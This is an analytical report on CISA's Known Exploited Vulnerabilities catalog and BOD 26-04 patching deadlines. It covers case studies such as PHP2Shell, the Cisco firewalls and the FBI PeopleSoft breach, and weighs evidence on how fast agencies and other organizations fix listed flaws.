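Deferring flaws is safe only if CISA notices when attackers start using one. Once CISA lists the flaw, a federal agency has 14 days to fix it. If attackers had already been using it unnoticed for months, the agency will have left it unfixed during that time with CISA's approval. The 60% figure therefore makes the catalog's gaps and delays matter more than they did under BOD 22-01. A listing was the only trigger under that directive, but it didn't tell agencies that other flaws could wait.

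Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, a security company, raises a different objection in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. He welcomes the move away from CVSS, but says the four questions cover only the vulnerable component, not whether an attacker could move from there to accounts with broad network privileges. A flaw that gives partial control of a machine used by administrators may be more dangerous than one that gives total control of an isolated machine. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing privileged accounts, so Greene has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right that the questions have this limit. They also don't account for chained flaws. Each flaw has its own deadline, so two that each give partial control may together give total control without either deadline getting shorter.

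### Attackers who arrive before the patch

Even a three-day deadline may be too slow. M-Trends 2026, a report by the security company Mandiant, reportedly put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came a week before the patch on average. If most attacks followed that pattern, no patching deadline could prevent the first break-ins.

But the average time from patch to first attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days. Agencies that applied every patch within three days of its release would still fix nine of the ten flaws before attackers exploited them. Calculating the mean also requires knowing when attacks began, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that such dates are often unreliable.

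A deadline can also help after the first attack. The people who discover a zero-day often keep it to themselves and use it against a few chosen targets. Many more attackers can use it once the flaw and exploit code are public. An agency that patches on the third day is too late to stop the original attackers but may be in time to stop those who follow.

AI could leave agencies less time to do this by helping attackers turn patches into exploits. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos cuts the time needed to build exploits for patched flaws from days to hours. CISA was more cautious in its own warning about AI and gave no figures. If working exploits become available within hours, a machine that an agency patches on the third day will have been vulnerable for most of three days. CISA could shorten the deadline again, but Butera's answer about 24 hours suggests agencies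 can't patch much faster.

CISA's response to this problem is forensic triage, in which an agency checks whether attackers got in before it patched. CISA's implementation guidance, as summarized by Inside Privacy, recommends a timetable. Within two hours of a listing, the agency works out which machines may be affected and sets up a way to communicate that doesn't depend on them. During the first day, it copies data that would vanish if the machines lost power, installs the patch, and starts to isolate the machines. On the second day, analysts look for unauthorized access, movement to other machines and stolen data. By the end of the third, they write a report and decide whether to escalate.

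The agency has to collect evidence before it patches, because installing a patch often requires restarting the machine, which erases its memory. Collecting the evidence first makes the three-day deadline harder to meet. Butera acknowledged that triage would be new to some agencies and said CISA could help with the analysis.

The requirement applies only to listed flaws that give an attacker total control and are either automatable or on an exposed machine. It doesn't clearly apply to a machine that an agency patched shortly before the listing. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the guidance issued with the directive didn't address either flaws that attackers had exploited before CISA listed them or flaws that have no patch. CISA plans to update the guidance over time.

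### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Most of the world's websites run on PHP, a programming language. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server by sending it an ordinary web request, without logging in. *PHP2Shell KEV Deadline* (Reyes, 2026) dates both the patches and the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 21 October.

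CISA told organizations to patch the PHP vulnerabilities immediately, though it had not yet seen any exploitation (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). By the next day, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had counted millions of hacking attempts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*).

Nobody was sure at first that the attacks worked. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful exploitation and then withdrew the claim, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). The best evidence came on 24 October from honeypots, or decoy servers, run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. They recorded 35 commands that attackers had managed to run. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the evidence matched only one of the two flaws, and that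 Karimi's setup made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere.

CISA added both flaws to the catalog on Monday 26 October and told civilian agencies to fix them by Thursday. When Greig asked about the evidence, a spokesperson cited the rule that attempted exploitation counts as exploitation. By that rule, CISA could arguably have listed the flaws on 21 or 22 October. It may have had good reason to wait while experts were retracting their claims, but the listing came five days after the first attempts, longer than the three days agencies then had to fix the flaws.

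The full table would probably have forced agencies to act sooner. PHP2Shell looks automatable and seems to give total control, so an exposed web server would have had a three-day deadline even without a listing. Those three days, counted from the release of the patches, would have ended on 24 October, the day Karimi's honeypots recorded successful attacks and five days before the actual deadline. The listing would then have added forensic triage.

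Many agencies might still have missed such a date. By 27 October, almost a week after a worldwide alarm, owners had patched only about 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet, according to figures from the scanning company Censys that Greig cites. Those services are mostly private websites whose owners had no deadline, so the figures don't show how federal agencies did.

CISA's authority to set the Thursday deadline is less clear. Reyes attributes it to BOD 22-01, but CISA had revoked that directive in June. Greig and Constantin don't name a directive. BOD 26-04 was in force, but agencies had until 7 December to start following its timelines, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services.

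The most likely authority is BOD 26-04 itself. Some of its duties began immediately, and CyberScoop reports that they included setting up a process for fixing listed flaws on an ongoing basis. Agencies must also monitor the catalog and fix new entries within the time given, according to SecurityWeek. On this reading, CISA could keep setting a due date for each new entry after June, and only the full table had to wait until December. The three-day deadlines it set in August, and for FortiMail in early October, fit this reading. Reyes may have repeated the standard wording of CISA's older alerts. In one from July 2025, carried in a security news feed at Cal Poly, CISA told agencies that BOD 22-01 required them to fix each flaw by its due date.

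This is an inference from the directive's structure, and an agency that missed the Thursday deadline could have argued that no three-day limit yet applied to it. Agencies won't be able to argue that after 7 December. But for six months they could see exactly when a fix was due and could not as easily tell which rule made the date binding.

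## How compliance is reported, checked and enforced

To check whether agencies meet their deadlines, CISA scans their networks from outside, collects data from tools inside them, and reads reports that agency staff file by hand. Each agency's inspector general, an independent auditor, also arranges a yearly review of the agency's security program under FISMA.

| Check | Who gathers the evidence | How often | What it misses |
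|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Hygiene scans | CISA | Weekly reports | Flaws that show only from inside the network or after logging in; machines missing from the agency's list of addresses |
| Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) dashboard | Scanners and sensors inside the agency | A new scan at least every 14 days | Flaws on machines that the tools don't cover |
| Manual reports, at first through a federal portal called CyberScope | Agency staff | Every two weeks | Flaws that staff overlook or record wrongly |
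| Inspector general's review | Auditors | Once a year | Flaws outside the sample of systems, or open only between reviews |

Cyber Hygiene is the only routine check in which CISA gathers the evidence itself, but it can't reach most of an agency's computers. A payroll server behind a firewall could have a listed flaw for months without appearing in a Cyber Hygiene report. This gap has mattered more since BOD 22-01 began requiring agencies to fix listed flaws on internal systems too.

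The scans also need the agency's cooperation. BOD 26-04, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, orders agencies to take CISA's scanners off their blocklists. Presumably some agencies' defenses had been blocking them. Every quarter, agencies must also confirm which internet addresses and domain names they have exposed to the public, and list what they have added or removed since the last quarter. A forgotten web server won't be on that list and is unlikely to have the latest patches.

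CISA relies on the CDM program to check internal machines. Tools inside each agency record which machines it has and which flaws they contain. The results go to the agency's dashboard and from there to a federal one. In December 2021, CISA began feeding the catalog into this system, so the dashboards flag a newly listed flaw without anyone entering it. The results depend on the quality of the scans, though, and a scanner usually needs a privileged login to detect all the software on a machine and its configuration.

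CISA meant manual reporting to be temporary. Agencies filed their first reports under BOD 22-01 through CyberScope in January 2022, and CISA planned to move them to the federal dashboard that October. Those that hadn't moved by then had to update CyberScope every two weeks. More than four years later, BOD 26-04 still sets the same two-week schedule for agencies that haven't fully automated their reporting. That is too slow for a three-day deadline, because a flaw listed the day after an agency reports can be ten days overdue before the next report. The Government Accountability Office had already found in 2020 that DHS lacked a strategy for validating what agencies reported.

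Inspectors general can better check whether the reports are true because their reviews include tests on a representative sample of systems. They can find that an agency habitually patches late or keeps poor records. But an annual review will almost never test a particular server during the three days that matter.

### Knowing which machines exist

An agency can't check a machine it doesn't know it has. In October 2022, CISA issued a directive that requires agencies to search their networks for devices and scan them for flaws. CISA's guidance for the directive, *BOD 23-01*, applies it to almost anything with an IP address, including servers, laptops, firewalls, printers, internet phones and cameras.

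The directive excludes containers (packages of software that may run for only a short time) and software that another company runs as an online service. It also excludes systems with no connection to the rest of the network, although CISA warns that many systems people call "air-gapped" are connected through another machine. Some of these exceptions are practical, since an agency often can't run its own scanner on another company's service, but attackers can exploit flaws in the excluded systems too.

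Agencies must start a new scan every 14 days, even if the last one hasn't finished, as may happen on a large network. The agency then has three days from the start of the new scan to submit whatever results it has from the unfinished one, so some results may reach the dashboard 17 days after the unfinished scan began.

This schedule doesn't fit the new deadlines well. When CISA lists a flaw with a three-day limit, the next routine scan may be almost two weeks away. An agency that waits for that scan will miss the deadline without knowing it had anything to fix. To meet the deadline, it needs either an extra scan or an inventory that shows which machines run the product.

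Under BOD 26-04, the time allowed starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine and updates the dashboard, whichever comes first. So if CISA hasn't listed the flaw, an agency that scans slowly and finds it later also has a later deadline. In the PHP2Shell case, only an agency that found the flaws on the day the patches came out would have had a deadline of 24 October, while one that found them on 25 October would have had until 28 October. The 14-day scanning rule limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

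BOD 26-04 also requires agencies to track which machines outsiders can reach. They must label each one to show which organization it belongs to, what type of device it is, whether it is in live use or only for development, and whether it is public or internal. Agencies without full automation must send CISA this information every seven days in a machine-readable format.

Wrongly labeling a public server "internal" can extend its deadline from three days to 14. CISA guards against this by treating a machine as exposed if any method finds that it is, so one of CISA's own scans can overrule the agency's label. Wrongly labeling a machine as public only makes the agency work faster than it had to.

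### No waivers and no penalties

CISA doesn't grant waivers. Under BOD 22-01, an agency that couldn't apply a fix in time had to take the machine off its network. CISA accepted several ways of doing this, including shutting the machine down, uninstalling the vulnerable product or moving the machine to a closed-off part of the network. BOD 26-04 similarly lets agencies patch a machine, retire it or eliminate the flaw in some other way.

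Disconnection is a severe requirement, especially for the machines agencies are most likely to have to disconnect. CISA says that a machine an agency can't update is probably an old, unsupported one that has to run nearly all the time. It asks agencies with such machines to contact it to discuss their options and an "estimated remediation timeframe", which seems to mean an extension. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the guidance for BOD 26-04 repeats the invitation for patches that would cause "severe difficulty".

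Little happens under the directive to an agency that misses a deadline. BOD 22-01 required status reports but didn't penalize agencies that were late, as SecurityWeek points out, and the text of BOD 26-04 contains no penalty either. A fine would make little sense because it would only move public money from one part of the government to another.

By the end of each fiscal year, CISA must report agencies' progress in carrying out the directive, and any remaining problems, to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB's Director and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. OMB reviews agencies' budget requests as well as their security policies, so it has some leverage over an agency that keeps falling behind. But an annual report can come many months after a three-day deadline, and the directive doesn't require CISA to publish it.

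Agencies still have reasons to comply. CISA addresses each directive to the head of the agency, whom FISMA makes responsible for following it. CISA staff can see an overdue flaw on the dashboard, and the agency can't easily argue that the flaw is an acceptable risk, as it might under a broader duty. If attackers then use the flaw, the agency has to explain why it ignored a public warning with a deadline. These pressures are probably stronger than the lack of penalties suggests, but they depend on accurate data, because nobody asks an agency about a flaw that its report marks as fixed.

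### The Cisco firewalls marked as patched

On 25 September 2025, CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03 about flaws in two lines of Cisco firewalls, the devices that control traffic between an agency's network and the internet (CISA, 2025). It added two of the flaws to the catalog. Agencies had to identify all their affected devices immediately and send copies of memory files to CISA by the end of the next day, so that its analysts could look for intruders.

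On 12 November, CISA announced further instructions in its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025). Its analysts had found devices that agencies had reported as "patched" but had updated to versions that were still vulnerable. Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed* quotes CISA as saying it was tracking active exploitation of those versions at civilian agencies. The Record described the patching as insufficient to protect agencies from the attacks, which CISA attributed to an advanced group.

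The agencies may well have reported "patched" in good faith, because someone had installed an update, but the update didn't include the fix. Reporting the exact version number makes this mistake much less likely. CISA presumably had version numbers or similar data, because otherwise it couldn't have known the label was wrong.

The case supports both checking agencies' reports and treating them with caution. CISA found the error using data agencies had supplied, and a vaguer duty to "manage firewall risk" would have given it much less to compare. But the correction came almost seven weeks after the directive, and the devices were under attack from the start. During that time, an agency with one of these firewalls could have believed it had done everything CISA asked.

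Finding such errors takes people, and CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. The outside scans and the dashboard are largely automated, so they can continue with a smaller workforce. The work most at risk is the follow-up, such as noticing that a reported version is the wrong one, pressing an agency that is late, or helping it search for intruders.

Under BOD 26-04, CISA now has to maintain guidance on forensic triage and formally reassess the deadlines once a year, besides assessing every CVE ID. CISA caught the Cisco error after most of the 2025 departures, so the cuts haven't disabled its checks. But they have probably had some effect, particularly when several urgent listings arrive in the same week.

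### The breach of the FBI's jobs site

A year later, a missed patch at the FBI had much worse consequences. In September 2026, the hacking group ShinyHunters broke into the bureau's jobs website and stole employees' personal data. The stolen records included the street addresses of people who work with human sources, details of counterintelligence jobs, and medical and psychiatric files, according to *Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026).

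On 5 October, the FBI removed a contractor over the breach. Brett Leatherman, the head of its cyber division, told Reuters that the contractor had failed to install a patch "explicitly issued to secure the platform", which another organization managed. He named neither the organization nor the platform. Two sources told Winter and Satter that the organization was Accenture, a consulting company, and that the platform was PeopleSoft, Oracle's human resources software. Accenture didn't answer their questions about the patch. Kovacs (2026) also identifies the platform as PeopleSoft in *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach*.

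The FBI hasn't said which flaw the attackers used, but the most likely candidate is CVE-2026-35273, which was in the catalog. It lets an attacker take over a PeopleSoft server without logging in, and ShinyHunters was exploiting it in a new campaign that September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May to 9 June | ShinyHunters exploits the flaw as a zero-day, mostly against universities |
| 10 June | Oracle publishes its security alert; CISA issues BOD 26-04 |
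| 12 June | CISA adds the flaw to the catalog |
| 15 June | Civilian agencies' deadline |
| September | ShinyHunters starts a new campaign with the same flaw and breaks into the FBI's jobs site |
| 5 October | The FBI removes the contractor |

*U.S. CISA adds Oracle PeopleSoft Enterprise PeopleTools flaw* (Paganini, 2026) and *CVE-2026-35273 (GCVE-0-2026-35273)* (CIRCL, 2026) both give the June deadline. If this was the flaw used in the breach, the patch was about three months overdue by then. Even the old two-week default deadline would have passed in June.

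The entry is also evidence that BOD 26-04 gave CISA the power to set deadlines between June and December. The entry's required action, reproduced in Inventive HQ's *CVE-2026-35273* (2026), is for agencies to comply with BOD 26-04 and its forensic triage requirements, so CISA was evidently relying on the new directive from the directive's first week. Paganini instead cites BOD 22-01, which CISA had revoked two days before it listed the flaw.

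An agency could have acted by the deadline and still been open to attack in September. In June, Oracle offered a patch as well as workarounds, such as disabling the vulnerable component or blocking outside access to it. The security company Mandiant later found that ShinyHunters had adapted and was attacking organizations that had applied workarounds without installing the patch (Greig, 2026, *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns*).

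In the catalog entry, CISA told agencies to "apply mitigations" according to Oracle's instructions, or to stop using the product if no mitigations were available. BOD 26-04 defines remediation as eliminating the flaw, but its rule for the most urgent cases accepts "remediation or mitigation action" within three days. Applying a workaround would therefore probably have met the June deadline. It isn't public whether anyone had applied one to the FBI's site, and Reuters couldn't establish whether or when those responsible for the site had followed Oracle's advice.

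The FBI would have been responsible to CISA for the patch even though another organization managed the platform. The exemption for some intelligence systems might have covered the site, but that seems unlikely for a public recruitment page. The directive doesn't bind contractors unless their contracts say so, and agencies had only just received the order to review those contracts when CISA listed the flaw. Accenture's obligations therefore depended on a contract that isn't public.

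The public record also doesn't show what CISA knew. The site was open to the internet, and an attacker could exploit the PeopleSoft flaw without logging in. A Cyber Hygiene scan might therefore have detected the flaw, if the site was on the FBI's list and the scanner had a suitable test. If the dashboard showed an overdue flaw all summer, nobody acted on it effectively. If it didn't, either the checks missed a vulnerable public website or a workaround made the site look safe. The only known penalty came from the FBI, not CISA, and fell on one contractor after the breach.

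### Cloud providers

Agencies also depend on outside companies for cloud services. Missing a requirement can have serious consequences for these companies, because FedRAMP decides which services keep the certification that agencies look for.

At first, FedRAMP passed the patching duty on to providers in a fairly undemanding way. FedRAMP (2022) told them that BOD 22-01 applied to them if they held federal information, and added a column showing whether each flaw was in the catalog to the spreadsheet where they track unfixed flaws. Most providers under FedRAMP's older certification process continued to scan their systems monthly, which FedRAMP now considers insufficient.

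Six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04, FedRAMP announced that its new rules for detecting, evaluating and fixing flaws would become mandatory on 7 December 2026. It had planned to introduce them on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until the start of 2028. Providers that aren't ready by the December deadline have until 7 March 2027, but only under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify every agency. After 7 March, it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

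Unlike CISA's rules, FedRAMP's require providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise, which will often mean a shorter deadline. But providers can miss CISA's deadlines for fixing listed flaws if they have "valid technical reasons", whereas CISA gives agencies no formal exception. Providers may also mitigate a flaw instead of fully fixing it, for example by making it unreachable from the internet. CISA has confirmed to FedRAMP that providers who follow these rules will meet or exceed what BOD 26-04 expects.

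The threat of revocation gives companies a stronger financial reason to comply than any agency has. But revoking a large provider's certification would also hurt the agencies that rely on it, so FedRAMP may be more willing to revoke the certification of small providers than of those that hold the most federal data.

A cloud service without FedRAMP certification doesn't face this penalty. The agency has to keep its own inventory of such services and make sure their providers meet the directive's requirements. Under BOD 22-01, a commercial provider reported its unfixed flaws to the agency, which then reported to CISA. The agency usually can't use its own scanner to check software that the provider alone runs, so CISA's information about these flaws may depend largely on what the provider chooses to tell the agency.

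## Whether listed flaws are fixed faster

Organizations fix listed flaws faster than other flaws, and federal agencies fix them faster than organizations CISA can't give orders to. CISA's own data and outside scans by the security company Bitsight show both patterns. It is much less certain how much of the difference comes from CISA's orders, because most flaws in the catalog would have attracted attention anyway.

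### CISA's own results

CISA published its main results in 2023, when the catalog passed 1,000 entries. Goldstein and colleagues, all CISA officials at the time, reported that agencies had fixed more than 12 million "findings" since November 2021, over 7 million of them in 2023 alone. A finding presumably means one flaw on one machine, so an agency that updates a browser on 10,000 laptops could report 10,000 fixed findings. The total also grows as CISA's tools cover more machines. Agencies did a lot of patching, but the count can't show whether they did it sooner than they would have anyway.

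The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at the state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. CISA can't order this second group to fix anything. On average, listed flaws were fixed nine days sooner than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems.

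Goldstein and colleagues don't give the figures from which these differences were calculated. An improvement of nine days is large if the average was 20 days but small if it was 200. A 72% fall could be from 50% to 14%, or from 5% to 1.4%. They also don't say when the fall began, or whether the averages cover agencies only. They give the deadlines as 15 days for internet-facing systems and 25 days for the rest, which doesn't match BOD 22-01. The results may be right, but nobody outside CISA can check them.

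According to The Record's *CISA*, Goldstein told a House hearing that the federal "attack surface" from listed flaws on internet-accessible systems had shrunk by 79% between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even though the catalog had grown. He also warned the hearing that a significant budget cut would be "catastrophic", so CISA had a reason to present the program as a success.

The 79% figure depends on what CISA can detect. IANS Research reports that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses that CISA scans from. A flaw behind such a block disappears from CISA's external scans even if no one has fixed it. If more agencies blocked the scanners during those two years, the improvement was smaller than it looked.

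### Counting flaws that nobody has fixed

Average fix times usually cover only fixed flaws, which leaves out the worst cases because those are still open. Survival analysis avoids this problem by including the open flaws. Medical researchers developed it to study how long patients take to recover or die, including patients who leave a study before either happens.

Suppose a company has ten machines with the same flaw, and a scanner detects all ten on the same day.

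| Day | What happens | Open machines under observation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The company fixes three | 10 | 70% |
| 10 | The scanner loses contact with two | 7 | 70% |
| 30 | The company fixes two more | 5 | 42% |
| 60 | The study ends with three still open | 3 | 42% |

Each new share is the previous one multiplied by the fraction of observed machines that stayed open. On day 30 the share drops below half, to 70% × 3/5, or 42%, so the median time to fix is 30 days. The five machines that the company fixed took 5, 5, 5, 30 and 30 days, so the median for those five alone would be five days.

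The two lost machines count as open until day 10 and then leave the calculation. Counting them as open to the end would put the final share still open at 50%, and excluding them from the start would put it at 38%. The method assumes that they would have been fixed at the same rate as the machines the scanner could still reach. That assumption fails if, for example, the company had thrown them away.

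### Bitsight's outside scans

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used survival analysis on Bitsight's scans of 1.4 million organizations during 2023. The scans could detect 7,772 flaws, including 195 from the catalog, about a fifth of its entries. Bitsight looks only for flaws it can detect over the internet without exploiting them, so its data include web and mail servers but almost no desktop software. About 35% of the organizations had at least one listed flaw exposed at some point in the year.

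The median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Part of that gap comes from severity. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were rated critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organizations tend to fix critical flaws first whether or not CISA lists them. Edwards compared flaws of the same severity and found that organizations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-rated flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium flaws there was almost no difference.

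The result for medium flaws is disappointing, since CISA created the catalog partly because attackers also use flaws with modest scores. An organization that works from severity scores would normally leave a medium flaw for later, so a listing should make the most difference for those flaws. Apparently most organizations outside the federal government don't treat a listing as a reason to fix a medium flaw sooner. They may use a listing to choose among flaws they already consider serious, or the listed critical flaws may be worse than other critical flaws in ways the score doesn't reflect.

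Edwards also checked how often organizations met CISA's deadlines, which bind only agencies. Across the whole sample, organizations fixed about 40% of listed flaws on time. Agencies' on-time rate was 63% higher than everyone else's in relative terms. The average difference was about 15 percentage points, which implies rates of very roughly 39% for agencies and 24% for others. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organizations fixed 34.2%.

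Agencies did noticeably better but still missed the deadline for almost half of the most urgent flaws that Bitsight could detect. Bitsight may have overcounted the misses, though. An outside scan would register a fix if an agency moved a machine to a closed-off part of its network, as BOD 22-01 allowed, but Edwards acknowledges that some machines that look vulnerable may have safeguards that Bitsight can't detect.

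Size could explain part of the agencies' lead. Many federal agencies are very large, and larger organizations had more exposed flaws but fixed them faster, probably because they have better inventories and clearer plans. The 63% figure compares federal agencies with everyone else, including small firms.

Another of Edwards's results is more favorable to the directive. Government bodies as a group, including state and local ones, were among the slowest to fix listed flaws. Federal agencies were faster than average, so Edwards infers that state and local governments were slower. Federal agencies therefore seem to fix listed flaws faster than the organizations most like them, although they also tend to have more money and staff.

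The date when Bitsight began detecting a flaw also affects the results. It didn't start detecting one Microsoft Exchange flaw from 2020 until September 2023, long after careful organizations had patched it. Only neglected servers were left to find, and none of them met the deadline. Sixteen flaws in the sample had a success rate of zero, some perhaps for this reason. Edwards tested for the problem and found that it mattered much less than severity, deadline length or use in ransomware.

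Bitsight sells tools for monitoring security risks, so it has a reason to stress how slowly organizations patch flaws, but no obvious reason to favor federal agencies.

### The decline in 2025

More recent data on organizations in general show worse results. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. The sample included more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop.

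A company that patches 999 of its 1,000 laptops has not fully fixed the flaw. According to the cloud security company Wiz, 16% of the listed flaws in Verizon's data were entirely unfixed, which leaves 58% partly fixed. The 26% that were fully fixed is therefore a poor guide to how many vulnerable machines remain, though one unpatched machine can be enough for an attacker.

Verizon blames the workload, since the median organization had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11. AI probably wasn't the cause. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, before attackers' use of AI to find flaws surged. Verizon sells security services to businesses, but it drew on many outside contributors.

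One of them was Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026) draws on about a billion records from more than 10,000 organizations. Each record is one listed flaw on one machine. The table shows the share still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw. Each year runs from November to October.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
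|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open after 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Open after 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Total records (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |

Qualys emphasizes the first week. The share of critical listed flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025. Qualys, which sells automated tools, takes this as proof that people can't patch fast enough without them. But across all listed flaws, organizations did better in the latest year than in the first at every later point in the table. The share still open at 28 days fell from 45% to 35%, and the share at one year fell from 18% to 9%. The first year is an unreliable baseline because the catalog was new, but Qualys uses it for its own comparison.

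The seven-day figures also include flaws that organizations had fixed before CISA listed them. Without those, the share of flaws fixed in the first week after listing rose from about 19% in 2021–22 to 23% in 2022–23 and 25% in 2023–24, then fell to 21% in 2024–25.

Both measures show the decline after 2023–24. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) attributes it to volume, as Verizon does. Organizations closed more records than ever, but the number they had to deal with rose 78% in a year. Among flaws they did fix, the median time from detection to fix stayed at nine days, and the mean fell from 32 days to about 24. These two figures exclude flaws still open at the end of the year, so on their own they make 2025 look like a good year. The mean may even have fallen because more of the slow cases were still open.

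Few of the organizations in these datasets are likely to be federal agencies, so the decline doesn't show that BOD 22-01 stopped working. But it suggests a limit to what any such list can achieve. A list helps people set priorities because it is short, and CISA's list was growing faster in 2026 than in 2025.

Fix times also vary widely from flaw to flaw. Tenable (2025) studied 17 listed flaws in network-edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. For a Cisco firewall flaw that CISA gave agencies a week to fix, the government sector took 116 days on average, yet it was one of the three fastest sectors. Tenable's "government" sector isn't limited to federal agencies, so the average doesn't show how many of those agencies missed the deadline. For a flaw in Fortinet's FortiManager, even the slowest sectors took only about a week. For two flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products,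 the fastest sector took more than 260 days. Since all of these flaws were in the catalog, listing alone can't explain the differences.

### What auditors found at agencies

CISA doesn't seem to have published newer government-wide figures on how fast agencies fix listed flaws. CyberScoop reported that when CISA issued BOD 26-04 in June 2026, its officials cited Verizon's figures of 26% and 43 days as evidence that defenders were struggling. Those figures describe organizations in general. CISA has a dashboard with data from the agencies themselves, so it is odd that CISA used Verizon's numbers to justify an order that binds only agencies.

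The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025) provides the most recent detailed evidence on a single department. Inspectors found 9,384 cases in which the department had not fixed a listed flaw by the deadline, as well as 153,665 critical and high-rated vulnerabilities that were past due. The report came out in September 2025, but its report number suggests the project dates from 2023, so some of the data may be a few years old.

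Interior's problems were mostly organizational. The chief information officer's office had no inventory of internet-accessible systems, and it gave the department's bureaus too little guidance, so each handled vulnerabilities in its own way. The dashboard didn't readily show how long a flaw had been open. That history was available elsewhere, but some bureaus didn't know how to get it, so they couldn't check whether they were meeting the deadlines.

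An earlier audit found similar problems at the Internal Revenue Service. From September to December 2022, the agency had between 494 and 5,976 listed flaws past their deadline, according to MeriTalk, and it wasn't tracking 14 listed flaws. Auditors also found that it wasn't isolating or removing every vulnerable machine, although BOD 22-01 required it to. The overdue total varied twelvefold within those four months, so an audit that counts overdue flaws only once can make an agency look much better or worse depending on the date.

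FedScoop reports that auditors found vulnerability management at the Department of Veterans Affairs deficient in fiscal 2025, though the department disputes the review. The finding concerns the whole security program, not listed flaws specifically.

These audits show that large departments have missed deadlines thousands of times, but not what share of their deadlines they missed. Interior's 9,384 overdue cases could be a large or a tiny part of all the listed flaws it had to fix. The audits also don't contradict the finding that agencies fix listed flaws faster than other organizations, because an agency can be late in thousands of cases and still be faster than the others, particularly when most of them don't try to meet the deadline.

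### Whether the order made the difference

People would fix listed flaws sooner than unlisted ones even if CISA had never issued a directive, because listed flaws are more severe on average and attackers go after them much faster. Interior's inspectors quote an earlier Verizon report in which the median time from disclosure to the first malicious scans was five days for listed flaws and 68 days for others. A flaw under attack in its first week gets news coverage and urgent warnings from the vendor. In Bitsight's data, organizations fixed listed flaws known to be used in ransomware about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws, which suggests that they respond to the danger as well as to the list.

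The catalog's rules also bias the comparison in favor of listed flaws. CISA won't list a flaw unless there is something agencies can do about it. Some unlisted flaws have no patch, so nobody can fix them quickly, and they raise the average fix time for the unlisted group.

The choice of starting date causes a further problem. In the records that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, patches that came before the first evidence of exploitation, usually a catalog listing, typically preceded it by about 188 days. For many flaws, then, organizations had months to install the patch before CISA listed the flaw. If researchers count from when a scanner first detects the flaw, they credit the catalog with fixes made before the listing. In Qualys's data for 2024–25, such early fixes made up 12% of all records, including those still open. If researchers count from the listing, they measure mostly the machines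 that routine updates had missed, which are probably the hardest to fix.

Even the link between short deadlines and fast fixes is weak evidence that the order's legal force speeds up fixes. Edwards found that organizations mostly fixed flaws with shorter deadlines sooner, but nearly all the organizations in the sample were free to ignore the deadlines. CISA sets shorter deadlines for the flaws it considers most dangerous, and other organizations presumably worry about the same flaws.

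CISA's comparison of 72% with 31% comes closest to dealing with these problems, because both groups could read the catalog and CISA scanned both, but only agencies were ordered to fix the listed flaws. If the groups would otherwise have improved equally, publicity and advice account for the 31% improvement, and the order accounts for the rest of the agencies' improvement. For example, if 20% of listed flaws had initially stayed exposed for 45 days in each group, that share would have fallen to 13.8% among organizations not bound by the order and 5.6% at agencies, so the order would have accounted for about eight points.

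There is little reason to think the groups would have improved equally without the order, though. Their starting points aren't public, and a group that starts worse has more room to improve. The unbound organizations volunteered for scanning, so they may care more about security than most of their peers. That would make the order look less effective than it is. But many local governments and utilities have small security teams, which would make it look more effective. Organizations that joined the scanning service later could also have changed the average without anyone patching faster.

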